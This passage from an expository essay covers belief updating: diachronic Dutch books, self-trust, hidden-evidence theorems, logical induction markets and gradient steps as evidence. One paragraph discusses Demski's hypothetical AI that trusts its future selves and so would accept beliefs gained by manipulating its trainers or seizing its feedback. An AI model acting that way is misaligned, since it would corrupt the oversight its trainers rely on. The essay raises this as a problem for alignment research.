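| Buys the certificate | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Sells the ticket | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Certificate pays out | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| Buys the ticket back | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| **Total** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** |

Whatever her new credence is, the last two payments cancel, so she loses ten cents for certain. If she had expected her credence to fall, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. Unlike Lewis's bookmaker, he needs to know only her credences today.

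The property permits changes of any size, provided that the person's possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, average to her present credence. Anyone who plans to condition satisfies it automatically. The commuter, for example, expects to move to about 0.67 with probability 0.24 and to about 0.05 with probability 0.76, which averages to her present 0.20. A radical probabilist has no rule that guarantees the property, so for her it is a separate requirement. Judy Benjamin violates it when she minimises the divergence, because her credence in Red then falls predictably.

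Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the same result from the theory of markets without assuming any probabilities. Suppose that tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2, while today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, spend $2 on two apples, and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow he can exchange the two apples for the orange he owes, at either apple price. The general theorem is that such a riskless profit exists exactly when today's prices are not a mixture, with non-negative weights, of tomorrow's possible prices.

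Credences are prices for tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true, so today's credences must be a weighted average of tomorrow's possible ones. Skyrms derives static rationality, the constraints on credences at a single time, from this requirement. If p and q are incompatible and the truth about both will be known tomorrow, the ticket on "p or q" will then be worth as much as the tickets on p and q together, so today's prices must add up in the same way. The argument doesn't apply to someone who doubts that the truth will ever be known, and her credences needn't obey the classical probability axioms.

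Jeffrey's rule follows from the same reasoning in a special case. Suppose somebody will learn whether p is true the day after tomorrow, and until then will learn only what bears on p. Her credence in q will end up at 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if it is false. Tomorrow's credence in q must be an average of these two values, weighted by her credences in p and not-p at that time. If her credence in p is then 0.5, her credence in q must be 0.55, as Jeffrey's rule says. The argument fails without the assumption that she learns only about p. Following the rule is also not enough for coherence. A person whose credence in p is 0.6 and will move to either 0.7 or 0.8 is open to a sure loss, even if her credences conditional on p and on not-p stay fixed.

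### Trusting one's later self

The martingale property would hold for someone who regarded her future credences as noise, as long as the noise averaged out. Suppose she is at 0.6 and expects to be at 0.4 or 0.8 tomorrow, with equal probability, but thinks that A is 0.6 likely in either case. Her average is right, yet she puts no trust in the change. Skyrms's argument rules this out as well. It leads to a stronger condition, which Demski calls strong self-trust:

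P(A, given that tomorrow's credence in A is a) = a

The proof compares two tickets. The first pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in A is a and A is true. The second pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in A is a, whether or not A is true. If tomorrow's credence is a, the first ticket will then be worth a dollars and the second $1. Otherwise both will be worthless. Either way, the first will be worth a times as much as the second tomorrow, so it must be worth a times as much today. The ratio of today's prices is the probability of A conditional on tomorrow's credence being a, so that probability is a. Averaging over the possible values of a gives the martingale property.

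The person who expects noise sells the first ticket, for a = 0.8, at $0.30 (half of 0.6) and buys 0.8 of the second ticket for $0.40. Tomorrow, what she sold and what she bought will be worth the same to her, so she has again lost $0.10.

Strong self-trust can't hold in every case. One exception is the proposition A, "tomorrow my credence in A will be below 0.5". If she learned today that her credence in A would be 0.4 tomorrow, she could infer that A is true and should then be certain of it. Because of cases like this, Demski accepts that logical induction is right to use a slightly weaker condition.

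Ordinary forgetting is a more serious problem for people. Demski's later essay, *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), points out that nobody should defer to the beliefs she will have in a year about what she had for lunch yesterday. Suppose she is now 0.99 sure that it was soup and expects her credence to be 0.30 by then. The bookmaker's trades would guarantee him $0.69, but she would be silly to lower her credence today. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* concludes that such arguments can mislead people, and considers whether Lewis's argument for conditioning should be rejected too. Rachael Briggs had proposed a test to separate good arguments of this type from bad ones, but the paper objects that her test demands too much coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

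A sure loss across two days shows that the credences on those days conflict, but not which day's credences are at fault. In the forgotten lunch example, the later credences are plainly at fault.

Many philosophers therefore limit the requirement to changes that come from learning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, names forgetting, manipulation and misinformation as exceptions. Some arguments for the requirement in cases of learning don't depend on a bookmaker. A person should expect learning to make her credences more accurate and her decisions better, and each of these demands leads to the same condition on her expected future credences. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* extends the arguments from coherence and from better decisions to a more general mathematical setting. Someone who dislikes Dutch book arguments can accept the martingale property on these grounds,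 but must first decide that the change is a case of learning.

### Does she have to settle down?

Demski holds that changing one's mind once is never irrational by itself, but that doing so forever, without approaching any fixed value, is. Conditioning can't always prevent this. Suppose someone is sure that a coin is biased, and thinks it equally likely that the chance of heads is 1/3 or 2/3, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles her odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so her log-odds take a random walk with steps of equal size. Such a walk returns to its starting point infinitely often. Each time it does, her credence that the chance of heads is 2/3 is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves it to either 1/3 or 2/3, however many tosses she has already seen.

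A bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on "the coin favours heads" from her whenever her credence is 1/3 and sell it back whenever it is 2/3, making 33 cents each time. If her credence fell and never recovered, he would be left holding a ticket, but he would lose at most 33 cents on it.

The conditioner can fairly reply that her prior gives the fair coin probability zero, so she needn't plan for it. She could also have included it, along with every other bias, by using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Demski answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. Laplace's rule gives 0.19, 0.83 and 0.17 at the ends of the second, third and fourth runs, and its estimates never converge.

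The conditioner can add a hypothesis about runs, and the exchange can continue. Demski doesn't claim to know who would win, but adds that no agent could include every possibility among its hypotheses. Two agents playing rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other perfectly, even in principle.

Skyrms also argues that coherence entails convergence, but his result is weaker than Demski's. A coherent agent's credences over an infinite series of days form a martingale, so by a standard theorem they converge with probability 1, where the probability is the agent's own. The woman with the two wrong hypotheses satisfies the theorem because she is certain that her credence will converge, but it doesn't, because the coin does something to which she gave no probability. Demski's stronger claim depends on the bookmaker who buys low and sells high. By the traditional standard he has no Dutch book,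 because there is no day by which he is certain to be ahead. By the standard used in logical induction, unlimited gains at limited risk count as exploitation.

| Constraint | What the argument for it needs |
|---|---|
| Today's credences are a weighted average of tomorrow's possible ones | The agent trades at her own prices on both days |
| Martingale property and strong self-trust | She also trades in tickets about her own future credences |
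| Convergence, with probability 1 by her own credences | An infinite series of days and infinitely many bets at once; Skyrms credits Zabell with a version that needs only finitely many bets at a time |
| Convergence whatever the world is like | The looser standard of exploitation in logical induction |
| Calibration (of the things she believes to degree 0.8, about 80 per cent are true) | Also the standard in logical induction |

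Only the top three constraints follow from the traditional idea of a Dutch book. Seeing someone's credence swing back and forth for a long time does not show that she is incoherent by that standard, and no finite record could show that the swings will continue forever.

### The process and the pill

Demski argues that even if almost any change in credences is permissible, a person can still refuse a pill that would rearrange hers at random, because she trusts a particular process of thinking rather than whatever she will believe next. Suppose her credences form a series, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each comes from the one before through further reflection. She doesn't know what P₄ will be, but she expects it to be an improvement. The pill would replace P₄ with credences that didn't come from this reflection, so she has no reason to defer to them.

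She might also trust another person's process. She could think that a friend who has considered a question for as long as she has will have a better answer, or that the friend's answer will always be better, however long she thinks. But two people can both be coherent and not trust each other. If someone replaced her credences with a coherent stranger's halfway through her deliberation, the resulting series could be irrational by her own standards, even though each set of credences in it came from a respectable process.

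This prevents the view from endorsing the pill, but the view takes the trusted process as given and doesn't say which physical events belong to it. Demski admits that people have no precise specification of their own thinking and may be unable to tell a continuation of it from a disruption. Sleep, coffee and a conversation with a persuasive friend can all change what someone believes the next day, and the mathematics applies equally well whether or not the trusted process includes them.

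*Legitimate Deliberation* addresses this gap by distinguishing endorsement from legitimacy. A person endorses another set of credences if she now expects that she would adopt them on learning what they were. Legitimacy is the standard that her endorsements are meant to meet, though they can fall short of it. Being drunk, exhausted or asleep counts against the legitimacy of a person's beliefs, as does reasoning towards a conclusion she wanted. The essay lists dozens of such features and assumes that no simple theory will cover them all.

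Demski's main example is an AI system that completely trusts its future self, including later fine-tuned versions and new training runs. If it expected its trainers to teach it tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it would shut down today. But it would also accept beliefs it came to hold by manipulating its trainers or seizing control of the feedback. Demski therefore proposes training it to endorse future beliefs according to how legitimately it would come to hold them. Demski counts deliberately training a model to believe something false as illegitimate, so not every training run could count as the model's own thinking. A reader of the essay objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, and that refining slightly different ideas could produce quite different ones. This seems to be a real difficulty for a proposal that relies on small errors correcting themselves.

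### Any single change could be conditioning

Classical Bayesians can reply to all of this, as they usually do, that the person conditioned on something she didn't mention. A theorem in *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) shows how hard this reply is to disprove.

Let P be the old credences and Q the new ones. The theorem says that Q could have come from P by conditioning on some proposition E, in a possibly larger set of propositions, exactly when there is a number B such that

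Q(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every specific possibility w

There must be a fixed number B such that no possibility becomes more than B times as probable as it was. If there are finitely many possibilities, this only rules out raising a probability from zero, but with infinitely many it rules out a little more. For example, the Poisson and geometric distributions both assign probabilities to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the Poisson probabilities shrink much faster. Conditioning can therefore turn a geometric distribution into a Poisson one, but not the reverse, because the ratio of new to old probability would grow without limit.

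Let R be the probability function on the larger set. If conditioning on E leads from P to Q, then P(w) is at least R(w and E), which equals R(E) × Q(w), so Q(w) is at most B × P(w) with B = 1/R(E). Conversely, if the bound holds for some B, we can split each possibility w into a part inside E with probability Q(w)/B and a part outside E with probability P(w) − Q(w)/B, which the bound ensures is never negative. E then has a total probability of 1/B, and conditioning on it gives Q.

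For Jeffrey's candlelit cloth, the possibility that grows most is green, from 0.30 to 0.70, so B is 7/3 and E has probability 3/7:

| | Old credence | Part inside E | Part outside E | Credence given E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.107 | 0.193 | 0.25 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.021 | 0.379 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 1.00 |

The construction doesn't specify what E is. E might describe the light that reached her eye, or it might be a label that corresponds to nothing. The theorem applies equally to the bump on the head. If the bump raises a man's credence that he is an architect from 0.001 to 0.95, then some E with a prior probability of about one in a thousand would have justified the change.

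A single shift in credences almost never refutes an account of belief change by itself. Conditioning on hidden evidence, Jeffrey's rule on the finest partition, and radical probabilism all allow any shift that raises no probability from zero. To tell these accounts apart, an observer needs to know more, such as what the evidence was, which partition was supposed to stay rigid, or what other shifts might have happened instead.

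Huttegger extends the theorem to that last kind of information. Suppose someone's credences could change in several ways. Hidden evidence could account for all the possible changes exactly when her present credences are a weighted average of the possible future ones, which is the condition Skyrms derived from trading. The weights are the probabilities of the hidden propositions. If her credence is 0.6 and could go only to 0.7 or 0.9, no evidence could account for both possibilities. If it could go to 0.5 or 0.9, evidence could account for both, provided that the move to 0.9 has a probability of 1/4. The woman who lost ten cents gave it a probability of 1/2. The test is therefore much stricter when we know how often each change occurs than when we know only which changes can occur.

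Huttegger treats passing the test as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient, which seems the most that the mathematics can support. He considers a person who will end up in one of two states of mind, and in each will be 90 per cent sure that she is in the other. A weighted average of the two states is a suitable prior, so hidden evidence could formally explain the change, yet both states are obviously defective.

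### Where the hidden evidence might be

Demski describes a perfectly Bayesian flatmate who conditions on everything he sees and hears. The person living with him sees only that his opinions keep changing. For example, he no longer wants to get a cat, and when asked why, he mentions a hairball in a neighbour's flat, but nobody could list everything he took in. From outside, he looks like a radical probabilist whose credences have the martingale property. Jeffrey proposes accepting this outside view, even of oneself, without insisting that a full list of evidence must exist.

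Lewis thought that the two sides had different subjects in mind, with conditioning meant for an idealised subject who never mistakes her evidence and Jeffrey's rule for fallible ones. Huttegger replies that the theorem makes this difference smaller, because anyone whose possible changes satisfy the averaging condition has an ideal counterpart who conditions. He also recalls Skyrms's earlier suggestion about a machine whose engineer can see only its high-level probabilities. These might shift for no reason the engineer can see, while the machine conditions at the level of its own code. This explanation is possible only if the high-level shifts satisfy the averaging condition.

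Diaconis and Zabell doubted that their construction was useful as advice. To condition on E after the fact, a person has to work out, for every proposition A that interests her, what probability she would have given to "A and E" beforehand. This is no easier than choosing new credences directly. They write that asking the listener to list the vocal features that convinced her would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

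Schwarz (2018) complains in *Imaginary Foundations* that radical probabilism doesn't specify how an experience should change anyone's credences. Seeing rain through the window supports the claim that it is raining but not the claim that Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. Jeffrey agreed that there are norms about which claims an experience supports, but his theory doesn't supply them. Carnap had already asked Jeffrey in letters what determines the new probabilities that go into Jeffrey's rule. The experience alone can't determine them, as Garber's example of repeated glimpses shows.

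Schwarz approaches the question by designing a robot to find mushrooms. Its camera produces the same signal for a small cube nearby and a large cube further off, so a signal can't make it certain of anything about the cube. If the engineers fix the probability of each scene given each signal, every new signal erases what the robot already knew about which scene was likely. They do better to fix the probability of each signal given each scene and let the robot apply Bayes' theorem. But then the robot is conditioning on the signal, which requires it to assign probabilities to electrochemical events in its camera, and it shouldn't need to do that to find mushrooms.

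Schwarz's solution is to also assign probabilities to a set of bare tags, such as "A", "B" and "C". When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag and conditions on it. He calls the tags imaginary propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they needn't describe anything. Their probabilities record how the robot is disposed to change its beliefs about the world. Those beliefs, which he calls the real part, usually change by Jeffrey conditioning.

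For example, suppose the robot gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each, and a certain tag has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the robot receives the tag, its probability for green rises to 1/2 and the other two fall to 1/4 each. It then strongly expects to receive the same tag again from the same spot, whatever the colour, so a second look barely changes its probabilities, which answers Garber's objection.

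Schwarz's proposal makes the claim of hidden evidence more definite than the theorem does, because the signal fixes the tag before anyone knows how the robot's beliefs will change. The theorem lets a defender invent E after seeing the change. In a language model, the tokens of a prompt could serve as the tags. Schwarz acknowledges that the architecture doesn't guarantee sensible results. A robot with strange enough priors could conclude that the cloth is red after one look and blue after an identical second look. The proposal also covers only perception. Someone who works out with her eyes shut that 391 is 17 × 23 receives no signal that could carry a tag.

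## Logical induction: credences as prices that no efficient bettor can exploit

Someone who has never looked up the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7. Calculating the digit would move that credence close to 0 or 1, although she would have observed nothing new about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of how credences should behave in cases like this. The theory treats credences as market prices and requires that no betting strategy with limited computing power can exploit them.

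A person can be unsure what a computer will print for two reasons. She may not know its input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and then she can condition on the input when she learns it. Or she may know the input and the program but not have had time to work through the steps. The probability axioms rule out the second kind of uncertainty, because they require her to be as sure of the true value of a digit of π as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

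Dutch book arguments are just as demanding, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell a losing bet to anyone who hasn't. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting how much the bookmaker can compute.

### The parts of the market

The market runs alongside a deductive process, which outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but one whose shortest proof is long can take a very long time.

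Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and these prices are its credences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

A trader is a strategy for betting against the prices. It takes the day number and all the prices so far, including today's, and returns an order such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning the time needed to work out the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

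If traders' orders did not have to vary continuously with price, there might be no safe price. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore win at every price. A trader whose orders vary continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must do neither at some price in between.

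Garrabrant and colleagues judge whether a trader is winning by valuing its holdings in every plausible world. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes all the sentences proved so far true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still contain contradictions that no proof has yet exposed. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

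A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor.

Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and that its proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and its shares are worthless in any world where the sentence is false. From day 10 no such world is plausible, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

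A trader can also win on sentences that are never settled. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents together cost $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that could repeat the purchase indefinitely would exploit the market.

### A trader that buys low and sells high

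One proof in *Logical Induction* uses a trader that could, for example, buy a share when the price is below 0.40 and sell it when the price is above 0.60. To make its orders continuous, it starts buying at 0.45 and increases its order steadily as the price falls to 0.40. At 0.43, which is two fifths of the way, it buys two fifths of whatever it still needs to own one share. It sells in the same way between 0.55 and 0.60.

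| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | Buys 0.4 for $0.172 | 0.4 | −$0.172 |
| 3 | 0.38 | Buys 0.6 for $0.228 | 1.0 | −$0.400 |
| 4 | 0.50 | None | 1.0 | −$0.400 |
| 5 | 0.57 | Sells 0.4 for $0.228 | 0.6 | −$0.172 |
| 6 | 0.62 | Sells 0.6 for $0.372 | 0 | +$0.200 |

This cycle earns 20 cents. Every complete cycle earns at least 10 cents, because the trader buys only below 0.45 and sells only above 0.55. The trader is never down more than 45 cents, even if the price collapses while it holds a share. So if the price went below 0.40 and above 0.60 infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't keep swinging this way forever, and the same argument with other thresholds rules out endless swings between any other two prices.

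The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares and sold them at a profit, then did the same with 100 and then 1,000, would risk more money each time. Its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that produces one. Each day it does four things.

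1. It lists traders. Every efficiently computable trader corresponds to a program and a time limit that grows as a fixed polynomial in n. The algorithm goes through all such pairs, adding one a day, and ignores any program that hasn't produced a valid order in time.
2. It caps their budgets. Each trader has one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. If an order could cost a copy more than its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm shrinks the order.
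3. It combines them into a single trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for day n can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Its gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

As a simplified example of the last step, suppose only two traders trade shares in a sentence. One has a weight of 1/4 and orders 0.8 − x shares at a price of x. The other has a weight of 1/8 and orders 0.2 − x shares, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05 shares. These orders cancel, so the combined trader makes no trade and gains nothing.

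With many sentences, it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Each point of the cube is a list of prices. The function raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. If the function leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the combined trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0. None of these can make a profit. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough, which is why step 4 allows a small gain.

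If any trader on the list exploited these prices, one of its budgeted copies would too. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings, and its other members can't lose more than $2 in total, so its winnings would also be unlimited. But step 4 keeps its winnings below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. A provable sentence has a limit of 1, a refutable one has a limit of 0, and if A and B provably can't both be true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of their separate limits.

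If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. To show that the limit can't be 0, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on as the price falls. It spends at most $1 in total. If the price approached zero, the trader would buy unlimited shares in a sentence that no proof ever rules out. It might never collect anything, but exploitation requires only that unlimited winnings be possible, which makes the criterion stricter than a ban on Dutch books.

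Most of the other guarantees concern efficiently computable sequences of sentences, meaning that some program can write the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Deciding whether that sentence is true may take far longer. If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on any one input proves it for that input, but the run might take millions of days. The price on day n of "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying one underpriced share at a time and holding it until the proof arrived. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to 1, even while nobody can predict the output.

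Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had good reason to believe new ones before he could prove them. But the guarantee applies only from some day onwards, and the theorem gives no way to tell how distant that day is.

When the truth values in a sequence of statements look random, the prices approach the fraction of statements that are true. Suppose that one digit of π in ten is a 7, and that no efficient method of selecting digits, even one that uses the prices, finds a group with a different frequency. Then the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows.

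The guarantee of calibration is conditional. Take the sentences in a sequence that are priced at about 0.8 on their own day, and suppose there are infinitely many, all provable or refutable. If the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8. Otherwise, it comes close to 0.8 infinitely often but may be far away for long periods. For example, suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether a block's sentences are all true or all false. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next block, of 10,000, is false, the overall proportion drops to 10 per cent or less. When an efficient program can work out how each prediction turned out before the next one is due, these swings can't happen, and the average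 error goes to zero.

Logical inductors also have the martingale property in the limit, meaning that for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, today's price approaches today's expectation of the price on a specified later day.

They don't have strong self-trust, which fails for some sentences about the reasoner's own later credence, but they satisfy a version of it with limited precision. Choose a threshold p, such as 0.95, and a narrow band above it, up to 0.96. Let W be 0 if the later price of A is 0.95 or less, and 1 if it is 0.96 or more, rising steadily in between. Then, with an error that vanishes as n grows,

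expected value today of (W if A is true, 0 if A is false) ≥ p × expected value today of W

If today's expectation of W is 0.20, for example, cases where A is true must contribute at least 0.19 of it.

The soft edge avoids the paradox. A logical inductor gives the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 0.5" a probability near 0 if it supposes that the later price is exactly 0.5. If it supposes only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, on either side, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

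### Certain inputs, incoherent credences

Logical induction keeps some of what Jeffrey rejected, since its inputs are definite sentences that the deductive process never withdraws or attaches probabilities to. But it doesn't condition on them. The step that sets the prices doesn't use the list of proved sentences. A new proof affects prices only through the traders, by ruling out worlds in which some of them would have lost money and others would have won, which changes how much each can spend. A sentence's price needn't be 1 on the day its proof appears, although it has to approach 1 afterwards.

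Prices can also move between proofs, because new traders join every day and existing ones have more time to compute. The price of a claim about a remote digit of π might stay near 0.1 for a long time, then approach 0 or 1 once some trader can calculate the digit, before the deductive process settles the claim. Someone who works out with her eyes shut that 391 is 17 × 23 changes her mind in much the same way. She has received no signal, and her conditional probabilities need not have stayed fixed.

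Conditioning a logical inductor's prices every day on a sentence B that is consistent with the axioms still produces a logical inductor for the axioms plus B. But many price sequences satisfy the criterion for the axioms plus B, and the theorem doesn't imply that the conditioned prices are the ones the algorithm would have produced if B had appeared among the proofs. It is also hard to explain why the algorithm's prices changed on a particular day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the mechanism is "not very transparent" and leave open whether a more principled account of individual updates is possible.

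Logical induction only partly explains how Einstein's calculation about Mercury could support general relativity. As more traders join, the prices can come to reflect patterns in old data, which is a kind of learning from old evidence. But the algorithm finds its "theories" by running through every efficient strategy in turn, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

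Logical induction departs most from both Jeffrey and the classical view by allowing credences to be incoherent on any particular day. Jeffrey still required credences to obey the probability axioms at every moment, whereas a logical inductor's credences have to obey them only in the limit. On day 17 it might price B at 0.01 and "A and B" at 0.12, if no trader has yet corrected the mistake. Dividing the second price by the first would give A a probability of 12 conditional on B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1.

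A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after all its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A trader might make a large profit that day, but not an unlimited one. So no finite record of credences, however erratic, can show that a reasoner violates the criterion. This includes incoherent answers on one occasion, which consistency tests on forecasting models look for.

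### What it costs and what it leaves out

Nobody could run the algorithm at a useful scale. To check one list of prices, it has to go through the possible combinations of truth values for all the sentences being traded. Thirty unrelated sentences have more than a billion combinations, and the algorithm may have to check a vast number of lists before finding a suitable one. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal, not a practical method. They suggest that in a narrow domain, with very fast traders, something like gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks) might find approximately stable prices, but they didn't test this.

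A better algorithm can't supply the missing deadline. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every theorem and every level below 1, a day by which the theorem's price would be above that level and stay there. A program could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price missed a deadline. The price of a non-theorem has a limit below 1, so it would eventually miss one. But no program can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so no such formula exists.

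*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two further gaps. The theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve, and no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. Both gaps matter for predicting how an actual system's credences will change over the next week.

Logical induction also doesn't address how to act, or even how to choose what to think about next. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can concentrate on related problems, but the algorithm has no mechanism for directing its effort towards one question.

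### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that makes choices. In each round, the agent picks one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses replace the traders, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

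A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must keep testing such a hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit. The agent therefore can't ignore a hypothesis indefinitely if following it yields the rewards it predicts.

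Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, always taking the sure payment earns 0.45 on average and always taking the bet earns 0.5. Taking the bet only when the sure payment is 0.3 earns 0.55.

The two conditions lead the agent to this last policy. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. In repeated tests the bet pays about 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. Similar hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, and in the limit they raise the agent's estimate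 to at least 0.5 in every round. The agent must then estimate at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Since it can't overestimate on average, it must earn that much, which requires choosing the better option in nearly every round.

The theory also handles a choice that leads an all-knowing agent into contradiction. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards would also know which option it was going to choose, and would then do better to choose the other. But an agent that learns from experience gets 0.5 whenever it takes the first option and nothing whenever it takes the second. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is right every time the agent follows it, so the agent ends up taking that option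 almost always.

This supplies part of the missing account of action. The agent learns from rewards, so it doesn't need a list of proved sentences. But like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, so the agent might not treat the bet on π as a fair coin the first time it meets one. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, ignoring how its choice affects later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

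## How one gradient step moves a network's credences

Each training step adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted the training data. Since every answer depends on the same weights, training on one question can also change the network's credences about others. For a yes/no output, a short calculation gives the size of each change, which we can compare with the changes that virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule would produce.

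### The size of a step

Let z(x) be the network's log-odds for "yes" on question x, and p(x) the corresponding credence. The label y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The usual loss, log-loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. As z(x) rises, this loss changes at the rate p(x) − y. A gradient step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, scaled by a learning rate η:

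change in weights = η (y − p(x)) ∇z(x)

The gradient ∇z(x) lists how much z(x) would change per unit change in each weight. To find the effect on another question x′, multiply each weight's change by that weight's effect on z(x′), and add up the results. Ignoring terms of order η², this gives

change in z(x′) = η K(x′, x) (y − p(x))

where K(x′, x), the kernel, is the inner product of ∇z(x′) and ∇z(x). It is positive if the weight changes that raise the log-odds on one question also raise them on the other, and zero if the two gradients are at right angles.

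Suppose that η K(x, x) is 1 and the label is yes. The change in log-odds on the trained question is then 1 − p(x), so it depends on the credence the network already had:

| Credence before | Change in log-odds | Equivalent likelihood ratio | Credence after the step | Credence after a fixed ratio of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.9 | 2.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | +0.5 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
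| 0.90 | +0.1 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Any single gradient step is equivalent to some piece of virtual evidence, but the strength of that evidence is not fixed. The same example is equivalent to weaker evidence when the network already gives the answer a high credence.

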